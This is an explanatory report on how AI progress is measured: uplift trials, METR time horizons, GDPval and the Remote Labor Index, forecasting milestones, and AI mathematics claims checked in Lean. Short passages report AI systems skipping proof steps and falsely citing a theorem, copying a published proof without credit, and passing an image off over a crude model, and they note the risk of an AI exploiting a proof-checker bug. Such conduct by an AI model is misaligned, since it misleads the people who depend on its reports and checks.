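Another design compares two AI models, so nobody has to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, every participant had to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the progress from one model to the next on a single task, but doesn't show how long the job would take without AI.

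### The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent

A modest error in people's sense of time can't explain the speed of some large projects in 2026. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could translate by hand.

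*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November 2026, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer also estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

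That estimate is a personal judgement, like the ones that proved wrong in METR's first trial. But the programmers in that trial misjudged their time by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of that size would still leave GitHub with a large saving. Both companies have a commercial interest in these accounts, since GitHub sells Copilot and Bun belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The rewrites don't contradict METR's 2025 result, because the models were more than a year newer and the work was different. In a rewrite, the old program already defines what the new one should do, so agents can run both and compare the results. METR's programmers had to satisfy demanding colleagues and follow conventions that nobody had written down. For similar reasons, project maintainers later rejected many AI patches that had passed automated tests.

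### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with professionals on work that people are paid to do. Their first results, published within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, gave very different impressions of what AI can do.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and other professionals graded the results on 220 of them. The graders saw each request and ranked unlabelled work from a person and from a model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in 47.6% of comparisons. The result is easier to believe because OpenAI built the test and a competitor's model won. However, the grading was not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok sometimes mentioned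 its own name.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers have already completed. The researchers bought most of these projects from the freelancers, along with the client's instructions and files. An agent passes if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects.

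| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Office tasks in 44 occupations | Freelance projects, many in design, video, audio and 3D modelling |
| Graded set | 220 tasks | 240 projects |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Best score in autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

Both tests count a tie with the professional as a success, so their scoring rules are too similar to explain the gap. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, which weakens the seemingly better explanation that the gap comes from project length.

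The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web research, which language models do well. A freelance project might require an architectural model or an animated advertisement, and the agent has to use specialised software and check the result by eye. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. In some, a house's design changed from one view to the next. The early successes included reports and data retrieval, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

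Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval puts all the necessary information in the request, but workers often have to find out what a client or manager wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they got less context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. It also leaves out back-end programming, which current agents are good at, because reviewers can't easily judge it on a web page.

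### The newest scores

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval in December 2025 and that GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% three months later. On the Remote Labor Index, the record rose in under a year from 6 of the 240 projects to 38, or 15.8%, set by Claude Fable 5. The 95% interval for that score is roughly 11% to 20%, so the improvement is too large to be luck. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, which are too close to rank with confidence.

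Better test conditions contributed to the rise. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project, while the newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours. A second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 succeeded on about one project in six, so if it had used its whole budget every time, each success would have cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average price of $633. It often spent less, but a client would also have to work out which results were good.

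Human graders are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human grades on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human graders did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this. The AI judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress.

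Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Unlike most GDPval tasks, these tasks require a model to gather context for itself. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

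## Task length as a measure, and forecasts tied to milestones

Benchmark scores have no common unit, so 83.0% on GDPval and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index don't show how far apart two models are. In March 2025 METR proposed human working time as a unit. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no maximum, so it is convenient for forecasting. Other forecasters had already tied their predictions to milestones such as an olympiad gold medal.

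### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST has 97 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take 30 seconds or less, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script.

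To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts raise less than they would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.

Each model then had about eight tries at each task, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

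P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

If the slope β is 0.6, with task length on a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of task length lowers the natural logarithm of the odds of success by 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The 50% horizon must therefore be halved 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, times to reach the 80% horizon, which is about a fifth as long. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so with this slope its 80% horizon would be about 22 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

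*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper, describes a simpler model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Under this model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

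GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Objections and METR's replies

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a task takes human professionals, and agents usually finish much faster. METR's professionals were new to the code, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by an experienced employee. Familiarity with the code makes a large difference. When METR tested agents on problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a contractor's two-hour task would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

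The human completion times are also uncertain. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which might affect the trend.

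The shortage of long tasks became a bigger problem as models improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

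One of the original paper's main authors replied to critics in a January post for METR (2026), agreeing that people overstate the precision of the estimates but defending the long-run trend. An unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction, so the rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker one of the recent acceleration, which depends on long tasks whose lengths METR mostly had to estimate, as the author acknowledges.

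In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would seem to improve faster as its horizon passed through the range from two to 30 minutes.

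Critics also object that METR's tasks are too tidy, because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

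### A work week by November 2026

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

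The update includes much longer tasks, so the test has some headroom again. The longest task in the original set took 30 hours, so that set could not have supported such a result. But the full title of METR's update adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

The reported pace fits the earlier figures. An increase from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 is about 4.4 doublings in 17 months, or one every 3.8 months. At the original rate, the horizon would have reached only about 10 hours. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

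Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam compared them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, including figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the horizons expected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

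Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability, so they are not METR's measurements. Part of the gap is expected from METR's findings, since company researchers know their projects well and their work is messy. Impossible tasks could also distort the comparison, because even a perfect model would fall short of 80% if more than a fifth of the internal tasks had no solution. The slower growth is a more serious challenge, because METR had found similar trends for tidy and messy tasks. However, the evidence for slower growth covers only about four months at one company.

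### Forecasts that named a milestone

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the company Hypermind to forecast progress on four benchmarks. One was MATH, the collection of competition problems, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and their optimism about 2025 surprised Steinhardt. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022.

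In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had recently made their own predictions about the same milestone. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely.

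| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH by June 2022 | about 13% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, MMLU by June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Tournament experts, olympiad gold | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Tournament superforecasters, olympiad gold | 2035 | July 2025 |
| Christiano, olympiad gold by 2025 | under 8% | happened |
| Yudkowsky, olympiad gold by 2025 | over 16% | happened |

All of these forecasters underestimated progress, although a forecast of 16% isn't wrong just because the event happened. Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought gold unlikely, and agreed that a gold would earn Yudkowsky only one "bit" of credit, because his probability was twice Christiano's. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned about 0.13 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 92% divided by 84%. Their bet is only weak evidence of which of them is the better forecaster.

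The misses also have a common cause, since most concern mathematics with checkable answers, where reasoning models later improved most. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on another of Steinhardt's questions, about recognising images altered to fool the model.

Expectations about time horizons have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called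 the forecast much too conservative. A horizon of a work week in November is close to the upper end of Cotra's range, so the result was high but not far outside her forecast.

Kwa and colleagues' forecast is still open. They expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029, but thought it could come in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. A horizon that started at 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in a little over seven months. Longer-range forecasts depend heavily on whether growth keeps speeding up. METR noted in its January post that in one well-known model, changing one assumption about this acceleration moves the predicted date of the first AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

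### When the rules decide the answer

A forecast question needs resolution rules, which state what evidence will settle it. These rules matter most when a milestone claim is disputed. For example, a question about whether o3 would pass 20% on FrontierMath could resolve as "yes" on OpenAI's 25% or "no" on Epoch AI's 10%, so the rules would need to specify which version and whose test counted. A compute limit can matter just as much. o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, above the ARC Prize contest's 85% threshold, but the run used far more computation than the contest allowed.

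The olympiad predictions show how much a forecast's wording can matter. Yudkowsky first answered a question about the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest that required an open-source system, released before the exam, to write its proofs in a formal language. He objected that a company might have the ability but choose not to release the system, so he predicted only that the ability would exist. Google and OpenAI met that standard in July 2025 with unreleased models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. Neither result would have counted under the Grand Challenge's rules, and only Google's would have counted under a rule requiring official graders.

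Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the olympiad's hardest problem by 2025. He defined this as the sixth problem, or the third if that was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and the sixth was about algebra. In 2024 Google's system solved the sixth problem, which only five students solved. But the exception applied that year, so the third problem counted as the hardest, and the system failed to solve it. In 2025 the sixth problem was about combinatorics, and both companies' systems failed it. Christiano lost on the gold medal, but the event he gave a 4% chance did not happen.

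The number of attempts can also change how a result compares with a forecast. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH by generating many answers to each problem and taking a vote. With one answer per problem, it scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast of 13% but well short of the 52% expected for 2025.

In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, posted in December 2021, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best score by 2025. The question resolved at 94.8%, the score OpenAI had published for o1 in September 2024. At that time, customers could use only o1-preview, which scored 85.5%. OpenAI released the full o1 in December, before the question closed. If the question had closed in October, a rule against counting unreleased models would have excluded the 94.8% score.

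## Claims of new mathematics, from the Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

An open problem in mathematics has no answer key, so someone has to check the proof and also make sure that it hasn't already been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found published solutions.

### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions and offered cash for some of the answers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the questions on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

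According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the claim grew in three steps. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI joked that GPT-5 had "solved" Problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at the company, then wrote that it had done the same for ten problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on 11 more. Finally, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

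Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post.

Some of the criticism was also exaggerated. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. But Bubeck had said plainly that the solution to Problem 339 was old. The search was also useful, because a keyword search can miss an old paper that describes a problem in different terms.

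### What AI has since solved on the site

Even before GPT-5, problems that Bloom labeled "open" had often already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some of them years after they had been solved. In the months after Weil's post, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 more, mostly by finding existing results.

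The same mistake happened again at Christmas. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, announced that a model had solved Problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. On January 4, 2026, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and nobody found an earlier proof.

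Two Google DeepMind studies also report how often the company's systems failed. In January, one team used Gemini to go through 700 problems marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another team's agent solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

Two results from the spring of 2026 mattered more to mathematicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported that the model solved Erdős Problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price had given the model only the problem statement. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said the work revealed a new connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes.

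Then, on May 20, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. Erdős believed that, among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians agreed. The model found arrangements with more such pairs, using tools from a distant field, algebraic number theory.

OpenAI had learned from the episode with Weil and published the proof with comments from nine mathematicians. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Bloom was one of them. Another, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

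By August 2026, Bloom's site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open. Most of these problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other fields, so progress on the site is a poor guide to progress in mathematics as a whole.

### First Proof's three batches

First Proof, a nonprofit project run by mathematicians, covers a wider range of fields. It avoids the problem of forgotten solutions by using problems from its contributors' own research that they have solved but not yet published.

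The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The organisers posted ten problems and let anyone work on them for a week. They did not grade the answers or check whether people had helped the models.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much stricter rules for the second batch. The organisers ran four systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human input. About 30 experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning fixes simple enough not to need rechecking. The third batch, in October, followed a similar procedure.

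| System | Batch | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (harness, mainly GPT-5.5 Pro) | June | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot (harness, GPT-5.5 Pro) | June | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | June | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil (harness, mainly GPT-6 Astra) | October | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 of 10 | $36 |
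| Humanize (harness, open-weight Kimi K3) | October | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

The verdicts in the June report show that ProofCouncil solved six problems (1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9). In its October press release, First Proof (2026) said that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than in the previous batch, which implies seven in June. Seven is the number that the four systems solved between them. ProofCouncil returned nothing on problem 6 because of repeated errors on OpenAI's servers. It might well have solved that problem otherwise, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did.

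First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists two more entrants in October, Anthropic's harness Siege and an academic team's MerLean. Each of the ten problems had a correct solution from at least one of the five systems.

The scores do not show what share of research problems AI can solve. Every problem had a known proof of at most 8 pages in June and 12 in October, while a working mathematician doesn't know whether a short proof exists. On the other hand, the organisers had tried the June problems on several models beforehand, and none had solved any. The two batches had ten different problems each, so the rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model could be luck.

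In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost about 52 times as much. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

The open-weight result is the most surprising. Every solution from the Kimi K3 system to First Proof's problems contained major errors, even though an agent running the same model had solved formal versions of all six 2026 olympiad problems. Reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was ten months old. Olympiad success was a poor guide to research ability here, though Kimi K3 might do better in another harness.

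### Skipped steps and missing citations

In June, the referees often complained that the systems proved routine parts in great detail and skipped the hardest step. The worst case involved a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and it falsely attributed that theorem to one of Guth's own papers.

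Correct solutions could also fail to credit their sources. One problem was a variation on a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently answered. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of the proof line by line, down to the labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

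Yet ProofCouncil also produced the most admired solution of the batch, to a problem about an equation with random noise. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil used a different approach and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, at a cost of $313. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

In October, First Proof began giving negative scores so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. Citations had improved but were still weak. Referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They also gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average scores for writing quality.

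### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, eight days before First Proof published those results, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them.

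It was hard to tell which of the published results were correct. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and corrected 14 others within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but nobody could have read all 722 in a day, so the true share with errors may be higher. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quotes mathematicians who advised OpenAI as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

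About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that a computer has checked a paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result.

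This doesn't mean the mathematics was poor. Seven Lean experts responded to the release in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), and concluded that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They worried more about calls to translate all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible, which they thought could do lasting damage.

### What a proof checker guarantees

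In Lean, a mathematician writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It rejects proofs that appeal to "standard arguments" or cite a theorem that doesn't exist, so it catches the skipped steps that First Proof's referees complained about. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

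The kernel cannot know what the author meant to prove. Buzzard gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as meaningful, although no proof of it could pass.

Before trusting AI-written Lean code, someone needs to answer four questions:

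1. Does the formal statement say what the paper says?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Is the theorem that the code proves exactly that statement?
4. Do other checking programs also accept the proof, in case Lean's own kernel has a bug?

In August 2026, Lean's developers published a report on a bug that could let a false proof pass, and an AI system under pressure to produce a proof might find and exploit another. Compiling a long proof can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores to compile it.

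The first question requires the most human judgement. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement of the theorem alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI system wrote. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof had succeeded. A successful proof is reasonable evidence that the definitions don't make the theorem false, since a false statement should have no proof, but the statement could still be too weak, because a weaker theorem is easier to prove.

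A formal proof can also cover less than the announcement. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But the papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the accepted proof doesn't cover.

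Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority, because he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof. This is a fair point about understanding but a weaker reason for doubt, since mathematicians already rely on thousands of theorems they know only from other people's reports, and anyone with a big enough computer can rerun a Lean check.

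### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2.

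The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards, where the π on the right is the usual 3.14. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula limits the error of the estimate to about 1.1 million.

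In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. It did improve a related result, raising the share of zeros known to lie where Riemann predicted from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American wrote at the time that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". Forecasters didn't expect a quick solution either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus forecast just before the proof was around 2035.

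On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta.

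The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered each of the four questions:

- The formal statement had been in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
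- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contained no hidden assumptions. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. It passed the same kind of check with six kernels the next day.

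Nobody yet understands the proof in full. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, but it assumes 13 steps of the argument without proving them. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted making the original far longer than necessary as a joke. The length is a reason to doubt that mathematicians can learn much from the proof soon, but not to doubt that the theorem is true.

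### Who did the work?

Lean also can't show how much of a proof came from a person. For the Riemann hypothesis, the main evidence of this is Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz quotes. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and made dozens of suggestions that amazed him.

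Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result in its big release, to November 16. If his account is right, an expert chose the direction, another company's AI-generated mathematics provided a starting point, and Claude supplied much of the argument. This differs from solving a problem with no human input, as First Proof requires of its entrants. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. Nobody has published a test of how far Claude would have got without him or with a less expert guide.

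How much the user's expertise contributed affects what the milestone means for other people. Price's solution to Problem 1196 suggests that an amateur can sometimes get a new result by pasting a question into an AI model, while Alpöge's note describes a specialist who knew which partial result was worth pursuing.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Verifying the Riemann proof took one day because the community had agreed on a formal statement in advance. There was no such agreed statement for OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, also from the autumn of 2026. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry forces such as the strong nuclear force. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory's quantum version is mathematically well defined and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's proof covers only the first of these.

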